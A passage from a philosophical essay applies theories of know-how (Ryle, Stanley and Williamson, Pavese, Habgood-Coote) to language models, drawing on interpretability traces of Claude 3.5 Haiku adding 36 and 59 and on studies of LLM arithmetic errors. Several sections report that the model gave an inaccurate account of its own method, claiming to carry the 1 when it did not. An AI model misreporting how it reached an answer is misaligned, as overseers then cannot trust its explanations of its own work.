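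Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, replies that Ryle mainly wanted to explain what makes an action intelligent, not to classify knowledge. Someone may know that she could open a door by turning the knob, kicking the door or ordering a subordinate to open it, and it may be clever to choose one of these and stupid to choose another. If she chooses the knob, she may still turn it so hard that she rips it off. Her knowledge that turning the knob is a way to open the door explains neither her choice nor how well she carries it out.

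On this reading, Ginet's example shows that people act on knowledge without contemplating it, but it does not address the main question, which is what makes such actions intelligent. Stanley leaves the application of knowledge to automatic mechanisms, and Small objects that what such a mechanism does is not something the person does. For example, an automatic mechanism widens a person's pupils in fading light, but nobody praises the person for it.

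Julia Tanney takes a similar view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She argues that Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" as technical terms for a particular dispute, and that in everyday speech they often amount to the same thing. Her puppy knows how to sit when told to and knows that he should, but she sees no reason to credit him with two kinds of knowledge. She also asks why philosophers need to posit inner states that a mechanism triggers "appropriately but not intelligently", if those states were supposed to explain intelligence.

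If Small and Tanney are right, Ryle must also explain how skill differs from mere habit. Otherwise his dispositions are as mechanical as the processes Stanley appeals to. Their reading makes it less significant that a network's forward pass stops the regress. The pass stops it because a mechanism takes over, and for Small that leaves the intelligence of the performance unexplained. Anthropic's researchers could trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at 95, but on this view even a complete trace would not settle whether the model had added intelligently.

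## Intellectualist accounts of know-how applied to models

Ryle's regress argument does not refute intellectualism, so a language model that adds might know how to add by knowing some fact. The usual account of that fact comes from Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*. They hold that a person S knows how to do something if and only if, for some way w of doing it, S knows that w is a way for S to do it and represents w practically. The second condition needs a good deal of explaining. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, says more bluntly that knowing how to do something is the same as knowing a fact.

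S need not know every way to do something, just as Mary can know how to make pasta even if she knows only one recipe. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, the way might be the method Anthropic's researchers traced, which combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. The fact it would need to know is that this method is a way for it to add two-digit numbers. Whether Claude knows this fact depends on what it takes to represent a way practically and what it takes to believe something.

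### The argument from grammar

Stanley and Williamson's main argument is about English sentences:

1. In "Mary knows how to swim", the words "how to swim" are an embedded question, like "where to find an Italian newspaper" in "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper".
2. A sentence that combines "S knows" with an embedded question is true just in case S knows a proposition that answers the question.
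3. "How" is no exception, so "Mary knows how to swim" is true just in case Mary knows a proposition that answers the question "How could Mary swim?"

The argument is hard to dismiss because linguists developed the theories behind it for reasons unrelated to Ryle. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick opposes the account of know-how that Stanley and Williamson base on the argument, but he insists that a critic must either dispute a premise from linguistics or find a gap in the reasoning.

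The sentence "Mary knows how to swim" doesn't specify who would be swimming. It can mean that Mary knows how one swims, which is the generic reading, or that she knows how she herself could swim, which is the first-person reading. A ski instructor may know how one performs a stunt without knowing how to perform it herself. When people credit somebody with know-how, they normally mean it in the first-person sense.

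Claude said that it had carried the 1, which was a false report of what it did. But carrying the 1 is a correct account of how to add on the generic reading, and probably on the first-person reading too. On Stanley and Williamson's analysis, knowing how to do something requires knowing one way to do it, which need not be the way one last used. So Claude's mistake about how it reached 95 does not show that it doesn't know how to add.

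### Languages without a question word

In many languages, speakers can ascribe know-how without a word for "how". The French say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", and Italians say "Maria sa nuotare". Ian Rumfitt objected in 2003 that Stanley and Williamson had therefore overstated the linguistic evidence. Stanley replied that such sentences contain an unspoken "how". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply does not work for Russian, where speakers ascribe know-how with a verb, *umet'*, that never takes a question or a "that" clause.

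Russian speakers can also say, without contradicting themselves, that John knows how to play the piano (using the ordinary verb for "know" and a question word) but does not know how to play it (using *umet'*). Some critics infer that the English "knows how" is ambiguous, and that one of its senses does not ascribe knowledge of an answer. The encyclopedia suggests instead that the first half of the Russian sentence has the generic reading, so that John knows how one plays the piano but not how he himself could play it.

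An intellectualist can also argue from translation. If "knows how" correctly translates *umet'*, then a Russian sentence using *umet'* and its English translation are true in the same circumstances, so the intellectualist analysis of the English sentence covers both. This will persuade only people who already accept that analysis of the English sentence, which the critics don't.

Other critics think "how to swim" names a way of swimming and is not a question, much as "what I was given for dinner" names some food in "I ate what I was given for dinner". Knowing how to swim would then resemble knowing Paris, which also comes in degrees. However, one can say that Mary has always known how to swim and has never wondered how. People wonder about questions, so this sentence suggests that "how to swim" is a question.

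The argument from grammar supports intellectualism, though less than it would if every language worked like English. It also concerns only what sentences about know-how mean, so it cannot show whether a given network has the know-how they describe.

### The swimming lesson

The sufficiency objection is that knowing the right fact does not seem to be enough for know-how. A pupil whose instructor points out a way he could swim knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he would still drown if somebody threw him into the pool.

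Stanley and Williamson raise the problem themselves and answer that the pupil does not know the fact under a practical mode of presentation. A mode of presentation is a way of representing something. In an example by John Perry that Glick retells, a shopper leaves a trail of sugar through a supermarket. He knows that the person with the leaking bag is making a mess, but does not realise that he is that person. Once he thinks of that person as himself, he is disposed to look in his own cart. Similarly, Stanley and Williamson hold that someone who thinks of a way of swimming under a practical mode of presentation has certain dispositions, which the pupil lacks.

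Stanley later suggested that intellectualists could do without this notion, because "could" has two meanings in the example. The instructor has told the pupil how he could swim after training, but to know how to swim, the pupil must know how he could swim in his present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample that it credits to Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory and forgets how she swims, but her body is otherwise unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before, and somebody correctly tells her that this is how she can swim in her present state. She believes it, but she would still drown.

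The case is not conclusive, because losing a memory is presumably a change in the brain. Stanley could count the brain as part of Mary's physical state and deny that she can still swim in the relevant sense. But then the fact she has to know would depend on whether she still has the skill, so this reply does little to explain what the skill is.

If intellectualists need practical modes of presentation, they have to say what these are. John Koethe objected that representing a way practically just means knowing how to carry it out, which would make the analysis circular. Glick thinks intellectualists can answer this objection, but he raises another. In his example, a reliable source has told both Joe and Fred that a certain way of wiggling their ears is a way for them to do it, but only Joe can do it. It is natural to say that the shopper who doesn't realize he is the person with the leaking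 bag would understand his situation if he thought about that person differently, but nobody would say that Fred would know how to wiggle his ears if he thought about the way differently.

Glick also asks what dispositions a practical mode of presentation could involve. Stanley and Williamson hold that know-how does not require ability, since a ski jumper with a broken leg still knows how to do a triple back flip. Suppose a former jumper in her eighties remembers everything, while a man of the same age has read all about ski jumping but has never skied. Neither can do the flip. If she still knows how and he does not, she must have some disposition that he lacks, but it is hard to say which. The obvious solution for intellectualists is to accept that know-how requires ability, but this concedes a good deal to Ryle.

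Even if skilled people think about a task in a special way, this may be because they already know how to do it. Intellectualism requires the reverse, that they know how to do it because they think about it that way.

Glick denies that practical representation must involve the feeling of one's own body moving, a requirement that would exclude language models. Glick's argument is about people, who know how to perform calculations even though calculating need not involve any movement.

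### Practical senses as programs

In *Practical Senses* (2015), Carlotta Pavese tries to defend the notion by comparing it to computer programs. She starts from the philosopher Gottlob Frege's idea that an expression has a sense, which determines what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they determine it in different ways. Similarly, two programs can produce the same output by different steps. Computer scientists use operational semantics to describe a program's meaning in terms of the steps a machine takes when running it. Pavese says in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that these meanings are actual examples of practical senses, so there is no need to doubt that practical senses exist.

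A practical sense breaks a task down into operations that a particular system can perform. In *A Theory of Practical Meaning*, Pavese (2017) defines an operation as elementary for a system if the system can perform it but not a proper part of it. She uses "system" for anything whose behaviour people explain by ascribing mental properties to it, and she explicitly includes machines.

Suppose a system can add but cannot multiply directly. To represent 3 × 4 practically, it needs instructions such as "start with 0 and add 4 three times". A system for which multiplying is elementary needs only the instruction "multiply 3 by 4". The instruction to add 4 three times would not be practical for a system that cannot add. Whether a representation is practical therefore depends on who or what has it.

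On this account, the pupil lacks a representation that breaks swimming down into movements he can already make and combine. His thought that one can swim "like that" does not do this. If he had such a representation, he could swim, because he could perform every step. Pavese's practical senses therefore guarantee ability. This answers Glick's question about dispositions, but it means giving up Stanley and Williamson's claim that know-how does not require ability.

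The same task can have different practical representations at different times. Pavese (2020), in *Practical Representation*, compares the human motor system to an electronic keyboard. On one keyboard, a player has to press four keys to produce four notes, while on another, a single key plays all four. With practice, a person's sequence of movements becomes one unit, much like the single key.

The breakdown cannot explain why representing an elementary operation is practical, because such an operation has no smaller steps. *The practical mode of presentation revisited* accepts that the notion is well defined, but argues that intellectualists do get the order of explanation wrong for elementary operations and still have to explain what is practical about know-how at that level. Mosdell argues more broadly in *Modeling Practical Thinking* that Pavese's account is plausible only to the extent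 that human minds resemble computers running algorithms, and that it explains at best some of what people know how to do.

### Does the adding circuit represent a way of adding?

Mosdell's doubt also applies to language models. The network runs on a computer, but nobody programmed its method of adding. To apply Pavese's account to Claude, one first has to decide which operations are elementary for the model.

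The smallest operations anyone might choose are the chip's multiplications and additions. But if breaking a task down into these were enough, every network would practically represent every task it performs.

A more informative breakdown divides addition into the path that estimates the sum and the path that computes the last digit, since Anthropic's researchers could disrupt the second without much affecting the first. However, Pavese's definition concerns what the system itself can perform, and the researchers' ability to separate the paths does not show that Claude can separate them. An experimenter could ask Claude only for the last digit of 36 + 59, or only for a rough total, and trace whether it uses one path without the other. If it does, Claude can perform each path's operation separately. If it always uses both, adding two-digit numbers may be a single elementary operation for Claude,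 like the key that plays four notes. Claude might then have a command for adding that contains no method.

Column addition fits Pavese's account better if Claude writes out the steps and relies on them. Claude can easily add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1, and the written text shows how to combine these steps. So the schoolbook method Claude described is the better candidate for a practical representation of a way to add, even though Claude did not use it to get 95.

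There is still a serious case for counting the circuit. It divides a task into parts whose results together determine the answer, and Claude uses it in different settings. One of its features appears to represent an operation, adding a number near 57, rather than just a number. Under Pavese's test for distinguishing representations from mere mechanisms, a representation must be able to misrepresent its target, and this possibility must help explain what happens. A rifle's trigger doesn't meet this test, because we can explain how it causes a shot without saying that anything in the rifle represents shooting.

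Pavese's example is ideomotor apraxia, a disorder of planning movements. Patients can explain how to perform a task, but when a doctor asks them to pretend to brush their teeth, they make the wrong movements. They are not paralysed, and someone who cannot pretend to pick up a phone may pick one up normally when it rings. Pavese concludes that their motor commands prescribe a different task from the one they intend to perform. Something similar seems to have happened when Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude's feature for combining a 6 with a 9 with one for combining two 9s. The network carried out a different sum from the one in the text, and one might say that it misrepresented the task.

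The objection is that the circuit carries out a method of adding without representing that method. Most of the features the researchers found stand for numbers, such as a sum near 92 or a sum ending in 5. The method consists in how these features influence each other, and no one has yet found a feature that stands for the method as a whole. Pavese herself grants that one can explain how a keyboard works without calling its keys representations. Her argument about apraxia relies on the patient's intention to determine what the motor command is supposed to prescribe. If nothing in Claude intends to add, a wrong sum is a mistake only by the standards of Claude's users, as with a broken calculator.

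Even if Claude represented the method practically, Stanley and Williamson's account would also require Claude to represent it as a way of adding, and as a way for Claude itself to add. The tracing provides no evidence of either. The case against such knowledge currently seems stronger for the circuit than for written column addition, which remains a plausible candidate.

### Belief as a disposition to act

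An intellectualist might reply that this standard is too strict, because believing something does not require a separate inner statement of it. On the account associated with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if that proposition and one's other beliefs were true. For example, someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry.

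The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this account to the ball players who falsely believe they watch the ball all the time. Suppose one of them, Athena, regularly and intentionally catches the ball by a method m that includes shifting her gaze ahead of it. She is disposed to act as m requires, and doing so satisfies her desire to catch the ball because m is a way to catch it. So she believes that m is a way for her to catch the ball, even though she would describe her method incorrectly.

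By the same reasoning, Claude could have a true belief about how it adds. It regularly uses the estimate and the last digit, and this tends to produce correct answers. If Claude wants to answer correctly, then in Stalnaker's sense it believes that this method works, whatever it says about carrying. But Athena catches the ball intentionally and wants to catch it, so the argument applies to Claude only if Claude also has something like an intention and a desire.

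It is also unclear who or what would have them. The weights are an unlikely candidate, since they do nothing until somebody runs the network. A single forward pass ends after one token, so it can hardly have a lasting disposition. The assistant that the text portrays has goals of a kind, such as helping the user, but it also claims to have carried the 1. The most promising candidate is the whole system of weights and software as it behaves across many conversations, because it at least has stable dispositions.

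Stalnaker's phrase "whatever they are" also suggests testing whether a model can use the same information for different purposes. A belief is available for many purposes, so someone who knows a shortcut home can use it to get there quickly or avoid it to take a longer walk. An experimenter could ask Claude for an answer to 36 + 59 that is deliberately ten too high. If the circuit still computed 95 and later layers turned this into 105, the network would be using the same information for a new purpose. Llama already does something like this when it uses one set of neurons for both plain sums and calculations with months. Such reuse supports the claim that the model has information about the sum, but it does not show that the model has a belief about the method.

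Evidence for a belief about the method would have to come from how the model chooses between methods. Suppose a user told Claude that its immediate answers to long sums are often wrong, without asking it to do anything differently. If Claude then began to write out its working for long sums but not for short ones, its choice of method would depend on information about which methods work. That would be a reason to say Claude believes that written column addition is a way for it to add long numbers. It would be much weaker evidence of any belief about the estimate and the last digit, since Claude might know only that its immediate answers are unreliable.

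### Animals, infants and the cost of each notion of belief

A thin notion of belief such as Stalnaker's makes it easier for models to have know-how, but it also brings intellectualism very close to Ryle's view. On a common reading, Ryle thought that knowing how to catch a ball is a disposition to catch it skilfully. If believing that m is a way to catch a ball is also a disposition to act in a certain way, Ryle and the intellectualist say much the same about Athena. The encyclopedia suggests, following Stalnaker, that intellectualism about know-how may be best understood as anti-intellectualism about knowledge, belief and the mind in general. An intellectualist can still point to the grammar of "knows how", or argue that knowledge requires more than a disposition that leads to success. But it would be odd for intellectualists to say they had refuted Ryle if they agree with him about what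 skilful action involves.

A thick notion of belief avoids this. It might require the believer to be able to acknowledge the belief, or to have the concepts it involves. Claude does not acknowledge that it combines an estimate with a last digit, so its circuit would not give it a belief. The ball players would not have the true belief either, so the intellectualist would have to find some other fact about catching that they know.

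Critics such as Alva Noë argue that intellectualism demands too much of animals and infants. A dog knows how to catch a stick and a baby knows how to crawl, but neither can acknowledge a proposition about how to do so, and both may lack the concepts it involves. Stanley and Williamson answer that people ascribe knowledge of facts to animals and infants too, as when they say that Fido knows his owner is coming or that a baby knows her mother is there. Comparative psychologists also credit many animals with concepts. This reply works only if having a concept does not require language, so it already moves away from the most demanding notion of belief.

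It is also less convincing for insects. People may say that ants know how to carry food back to the nest, but there is less evidence that ants have concepts. The encyclopedia suggests a reply, which it traces to John McDowell, that behaviour can be goal-directed, as human skill is, and still come from a different kind of state. Human skill is open to rational revision, since people can change how they do something because they see a reason to, and ants perhaps cannot. An anti-intellectualist could accept this difference and still say that both ants and people have know-how.

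Ordinary speech will not settle the matter for models. People say that a chatbot knows how to add as readily as they say that Fido knows his owner is coming, but they also say that a thermostat knows when to switch on the heating. McDowell's criterion is more useful, because it may apply differently to Claude's written working and its immediate answers. If a user points out a mistake in a written sum, Claude can often revise the steps. Nothing the user says changes the weights that produce an immediate answer, though it can change the activations, and it may lead Claude to write out its working instead. If belief requires this kind of responsiveness but not speech, Claude might have a belief about column addition but none about its circuit, and some animals and infants could have beliefs about their own methods. Anti-intellectualists can accept all of this, since Ryle also thought that skilled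 people learn from their mistakes.

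## What know-how requires beyond getting things right

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59, but intellectualists and anti-intellectualists agree that getting sums right is not enough for knowing how to add. They have proposed several further requirements, most of which are easier to apply to people than to a neural network.

### Success without know-how

In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. Whenever she smokes, she taps her cigarette pack without noticing. Joe doesn't mind the smoke but can't stand the tapping. Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to, so she has the ability, but it seems wrong to say she knows how to annoy him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this is because she cannot annoy him intentionally.

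Claude is rather like Susie, since it said it had carried a digit when the tracing showed a different method. But ball players are also wrong about how they catch, and they surely know how to do it. The difference may be in how they respond when circumstances change. If Susie leaves the pack at home, her plan fails and she has no idea what to change, whereas a player moves when the wind moves the ball. On this view, Claude's false account of its method matters less than whether the method adjusts to new problems.

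### Know-how without success

Other cases seem to show that people can know how to do things they are unable to do. Stanley and Williamson mention a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident but still knows how to play, and a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt she can't do. In John Bengson and Marc Moffett's fuller version of the second case, an instructor named Pat has taught complex stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have competed in the Olympics, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. When they and Jennifer Wright described Pat to 190 people, 81% judged both that he knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

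In *Knowing How and Being Able*, Barker (2024) argues that neither case separates know-how from ability. A pastry chef who has run out of butter can't make laminated dough right now, so she lacks the circumstantial ability but keeps the general one. Barker says the same of the pianist, who could play again if somebody restored her hands. Barker thinks Pat knows how one does the stunts but not how he could do them himself.

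Bengson and Moffett reply by comparing Pat with Albert, a scientist who has never skied but knows which muscles a skier has to contract. They say only Pat knows how to do the stunts, because he is in a state that could guide someone in doing them intentionally. Barker answers that Albert's knowledge could also guide a skier. This seems right, and it leaves Bengson and Moffett unable to credit Pat with know-how while denying it to Albert.

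If know-how requires general ability, a model that multiplies correctly when it writes out the steps does not lose its know-how when a user demands a one-word answer. Like the chef, it only lacks the right circumstances. It is harder to say whether Llama lost its know-how when researchers silenced 28 of its neurons and its addition collapsed. Barker argues that the pianist keeps her general ability because she could play if her hands were restored. But switching the neurons back on also restores Llama's addition, and curing a pianist's amnesia would restore her playing. The test therefore needs an independent way to distinguish a skill from the conditions for using it. For people, the body provides a rough way to do this, but a network has no obvious counterpart.

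### Intention, control, understanding and answers

The most popular further condition is intention. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that a person who does something intentionally knows how to do it, and many add that knowing how to do something requires the ability to do it intentionally.

Intellectualists use intentional action to argue that know-how involves knowing facts about the means to an end. They say that acting intentionally requires a plan, which includes beliefs about these means. The beliefs must amount to knowledge, because someone who cuts the right wire by luck does not defuse a bomb intentionally. Kieran Setiya objects that a man who has recovered from paralysis may clench his fist intentionally without believing that he can. Pavese replies that the man may still be fairly confident of succeeding, and that such confidence can amount to knowledge.

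Ellen Fridland emphasises control, describing a skill as a function from intentions to actions that works through "control structures", such as attention and strategic control. Piñeros Glasscock's *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How* illustrates what control adds with a novice cook making paella, who turns down the heat if the rice begins to burn and adds more stock if she spills some. But someone who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies can't see how many are coming out and can only hope that all ten do.

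A forward pass resembles the carbon copier in one respect, because the network has no access to its answer until the pass ends. Later layers can correct what earlier ones computed, but nothing that happens outside the network can affect the pass. A model that writes out its working is more like the cook, because it can detect a wrong digit and go back. An experimenter can plant errors in the working to test whether the model does this reliably.

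David Löwenstein holds that know-how is the ability to do something intelligently, guided by an understanding of the activity. For instance, someone who understands addition knows that the sum of two positive numbers is larger than either number. She would reject 41 as the sum of 36 and 59 if she noticed that it is smaller than 59. A model can easily state this rule, but to meet Löwenstein's condition it would also have to use it, for example by rejecting an impossible total in a long calculation without being asked to check.

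In *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*, Habgood-Coote proposes a compromise between the two camps. He agrees with intellectualists that know-how relates a person to answers to the question "how to do it?", but he thinks it consists in the ability to produce those answers "on the fly". When we say that Elsa knows how to calm people down, we probably mean that she can work out what will calm this particular person now, not that she has memorised one method. The answers need not be in words, and a climber may be able to find them only when the holds are in front of her.

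For a model, answering "what is 36 + 59?" is different from answering "how does one add 36 and 59?" Claude's circuit plainly does the first. When a model writes out its working, each line settles what to do next, which is close to what Habgood-Coote describes. If the circuit also counts as answering the "how" question, without words, because its early features determine what later ones do, then almost any process with several steps counts too, including a pocket calculator's. Habgood-Coote avoids this result by requiring the answers to be knowledge, which brings back the intellectualist's question of whether the circuit knows anything.

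### Habits, heuristics and algorithms

Ryle did not think that every reliable performance shows know-how. He contrasted habits, which people acquire by drill and carry out automatically, with intelligent capacities, which involve paying attention to the conditions. A mountaineer on difficult ground, he says, is "concomitantly walking and teaching himself how to walk". This contrast suggests comparing three ways a model might add numbers.

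At one extreme, a model might store the answer to each sum separately, which would be the purest case of drill. It could answer every sum in its training data correctly and still fail on a sum it hadn't seen.

A general algorithm such as column addition is at the other extreme. It works for numbers of any length, so it handles new cases without new training. Following it doesn't necessarily take intelligence, though, since a person can carry digits by rote.

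Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something between memorization and a general algorithm. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They identified the neurons that mattered most for the answer, 200 in each of Llama 3 8B's last 16 layers, and recorded which problems activated each one. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each of these "heuristics" slightly raises the probability of many answers, and the model answers 158 because enough of them raise the probability of that number at once. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the neurons to at least one heuristic.

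They then removed one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that the heuristic applied to, and by less on other problems. Memorised answers wouldn't produce this pattern, since each neuron serves many different sums. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable heuristics on average than those it got right, so the mistakes were not due to a lack of heuristics. However, the heuristics gave slightly less support to the correct number when the model was wrong.

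The heuristics may be more closely related than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories by looking for patterns that people can recognise. Feucht and colleagues later found, in a closely related model, that groups of neurons each compute the sum's position on one circle. A neuron that responds to even numbers might look like an isolated rule of thumb in the first study and like part of an orderly method in the second. But Nikankin and colleagues maintain that such periodic patterns are only part of the mechanism.

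Even a bag of heuristics might count as know-how, because many skilled people, such as doctors and chess players, rely on a large number of narrow rules. Ryle's contrast requires the performance to adjust to new cases, so a better test is to change the task. In base 8, for example, people carry at eight instead of ten, so 36 + 57 is 115. A model that answers 93 is adding in base 10 by habit, whereas one that carries at eight in its written working has adapted its method. An invented notation would be a stricter test, because training data contain some arithmetic in base 8.

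### Is partial coverage partial know-how?

A long series of correct sums cannot prove that a model has a general rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, borrow this argument from Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The argument applies equally to people, so it is no special reason to doubt models.

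Barman and colleagues also argue from experiments that a model that had learned the rule for addition should get gradually worse on longer numbers, as memory and precision run out. Instead, the models they tested were almost perfect on lengths that occurred in training and collapsed on longer ones. Six published methods for making models generalise often moved the point of collapse but did not remove it.

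Larger commercial models seem to fail less abruptly. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models, most of them from 2025, to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell with length for every model that did not run code. Most errors came from shifting one number sideways before adding, or from carrying wrongly in borderline cases, where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10. Together these explained 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

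The borderline errors were largely independent of each other. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and twenty borderline carries, this is about 82%. A careful clerk who occasionally slips would produce the same pattern and would still know how to add. But a model that estimated whether the lower digits reach ten would also go wrong mainly in borderline cases, so the errors do not show that GPT-5 adds in columns. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits numbers into groups of three digits, which is unrelated to the rule for addition.

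A model may also use different methods for numbers of different lengths. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that Gemini Pro's errors did not follow a regular curve as the numbers got longer, but they did once the prompt made it work through the digits by a fixed procedure. The paper suggests that the model had been switching between algorithms. If so, it could follow a general method when prompted to, but did not always use one otherwise.

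Failing on very long numbers does not always show a lack of know-how. Bengson and Moffett describe Louis, a mathematician who knows an algorithm for finding any digit of π but could never reach the digit in position $10^{46}$. Barker says Louis has the relevant ability because he can start the calculation, even though he will never finish it. A model is like Louis if it follows a correct procedure until it runs out of space, but not if it starts guessing at the twentieth digit.

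Whether partial coverage counts as partial know-how also depends on what the parts are. Ryle argued against intellectualism that people can know in part how to do something but cannot partly know a fact. Pavese replies that someone can know in part who came to the party, by knowing some of the facts that make up the answer. Similarly, she says, someone can know part of the answer to the question of how to do something, or know a better answer than someone else does.

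On Pavese's account, a table with half of all two-digit sums does not amount to partial knowledge of how to add, because it contains no part of the answer to how one adds. A model that computes the last digit reliably but estimates the sum's size badly has a better claim to partial know-how, because finding the last digit is part of a method. Heuristics fall somewhere between these cases. The rule that even numbers have even sums helps with many problems, while a neuron for results between 150 and 180 covers only a small range.

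Piñeros Glasscock has a separate reason to think that know-how comes in degrees. The novice cook makes her paella intentionally, so she must know how to make it, but she is still learning how, so it seems she can't know yet. He concludes that she knows how to some degree and is learning to know it better. It also seems most sensible to say that a model that adds short numbers well and long ones badly knows how to add to some degree, provided it meets the other conditions for know-how.

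### Do models have intentions?

Intention is the condition that models are most likely to fail. If knowing how to do something requires the ability to do it intentionally, and models have no intentions, then they don't know how to do anything, however well they perform.

Piñeros Glasscock thinks that know-how is tied to intentions that the agent itself can represent, not to those that others attribute to it to make sense of its behaviour. In an example borrowed from Gareth Evans, someone goes to a radio station to complain and is told, "Then you want to see Mr X of our legal department." The reply makes sense of what the visitor is doing, though he has never heard of Mr X and may not know what a legal department is. Similarly, saying that a model is "trying" to fix a program does little to settle whether the model can represent that intention itself.

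A stronger reply to the objection is based on AI agents, in which software runs a model repeatedly, carries out the actions it outputs and gives it the results as text. Some agents work on a single task for hours. An agent repairing a program might run a test, read the error message, change a line and run the test again. Its steps serve a further goal, and it changes them when something goes wrong. These same features make the cook's behaviour intentional.

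The length of the tasks an agent can complete is not in itself good evidence of know-how, because it measures success, and Susie would also succeed if annoying Joe took all day. Changing the goal halfway through would be more informative. For example, if the user no longer needs a report but still wants the data behind it, a test could check whether the agent stops formatting the report and continues collecting data.

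Even an agent that passed this test might not have the kind of intentions Piñeros Glasscock requires. It stays on task partly because the user's instruction remains in the text the model reads on every pass. People also rely on written reminders, but they can usually say what they were doing if they lose them. The model has also learned from many descriptions of people pursuing goals, and it may be imitating those descriptions without having a goal.

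Even if an agent intends to repair a program, it would not intend everything its network does along the way. Someone who intentionally drives home also changes gear intentionally, but does not intentionally digest lunch. If an agent has to add 36 and 59 to complete a table, giving the total is a step towards its goal, but the steps in which its network estimates the sum and finds the last digit may be more like digestion. This would not by itself prevent the agent from knowing how to add. Ball players who intend to catch a ball know how to do so, even though they do not intend to shift their gaze ahead of it.

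## Whether knowing how requires being able to say how

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly and then described a method it had not used. For that reason alone, someone might deny that it knows how to add, appealing to the idea, much older than Ryle, that people who know how to do something can explain how they do it.

### Plato's cook and Craig's teacher

In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates says that cookery is only a knack and not an art (*technê*, meaning craft or skill), because it "has no account to give" of the real nature of what it uses and cannot explain why anything has the effect it does. He calls medicine an art because doctors have investigated the patient's nature and the reasons for the treatment, and can explain both. Later in the dialogue, he says that cooks rely on routine and on remembering what usually happens.

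Plato's test requires explaining why a method works, as well as listing its steps. A cook who could recite a recipe would still fail if she could not say why the dish gives pleasure. By this standard, Claude might have an art of column addition but only a knack for quick sums. It can presumably explain that carrying works because ten ones make one ten, but it did not even mention the estimate that its quick method relies on.

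Explanations of this kind are valuable because a doctor who knows why a treatment works can better predict when it will fail. That is a reason to prefer doctors who understand their treatments, but it doesn't show that a cook whose dinners always turn out well must be able to explain why in order to know how to cook. It is unclear which side of the modern dispute Plato would take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Gould argued that knowledge for Plato is ultimately knowing how to be good, while Gregory Vlastos objected that Socrates tries to make people better by correcting their false beliefs.

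Edward Craig sets a weaker requirement in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). He thinks people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants, and he ties know-how to learners' similar need to find someone who can teach them. A teacher can teach by demonstrating, so a swimmer with no theory of swimming may still count as knowing how to swim.

Ryle also thought that people exercise know-how when they teach. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch shows it by tying one, but also by instructing pupils and noticing their mistakes. For Ryle, these are only some of the many ways to exercise the same know-how. Glick mentions a self-taught skier who cannot offer any helpful instruction, and it would be strange to say that she doesn't know how to ski. Teaching seems to be good evidence of know-how but not a requirement for it.

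Claude could probably teach a child to add, but the child would learn to add in columns, not by Claude's own quick method. Claude therefore meets the requirement if know-how only requires being able to teach the task, but not if it requires being able to pass on one's own method. Most adults who teach children to catch don't meet the stricter requirement either. They tell the children to keep their eyes on the ball, and the children work out the rest by trying.

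### The argument from articulability

Some opponents of intellectualism turn the gap between doing and saying into an argument:

1. Someone who knows a fact can state it.
2. Many people who know how to do something cannot state how they do it.
3. So their know-how is not knowledge of a fact.

The second premise is easy to support. Asked how to ride a bicycle, a cyclist might say that you pedal, keep your balance and steer left to turn left. But plenty of people who can't ride could say the same, and the cyclist soon runs out of things to add. Stephen Schiffer makes this point against Stanley and Williamson. The cyclist seems to differ from those people in her ability to do these things, not in how many of them she knows.

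Intellectualists reject the first premise. They say it confuses knowing how to do something with knowing how to explain it, an objection that goes back to Jerry Fodor. Explaining is a separate skill that requires the right vocabulary and a sense of what the listener doesn't understand. A cyclist may lack this skill and still know the relevant fact about cycling.

Stanley replies more boldly that people can always put their know-how into words if they may use words like "this" and "that". A punch-drunk boxer who says "this is the way" as he swings his fists seems to know that what he says is true. His sentence depends on a gesture, but so does "This is the tool for the job", which clearly can express knowledge of a fact.

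The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a weakness in this reply. On any one occasion, a person may carry out only part of a way of doing something. The boxer might demonstrate how he answers a jab, but his way of fighting also covers hooks, feints and opponents who back away, and it isn't obvious that "this" refers to his whole way of fighting. An intellectualist can instead hold that practical concepts differ from the concepts people express in speech, so someone may know a fact through practical concepts without being able to say it.

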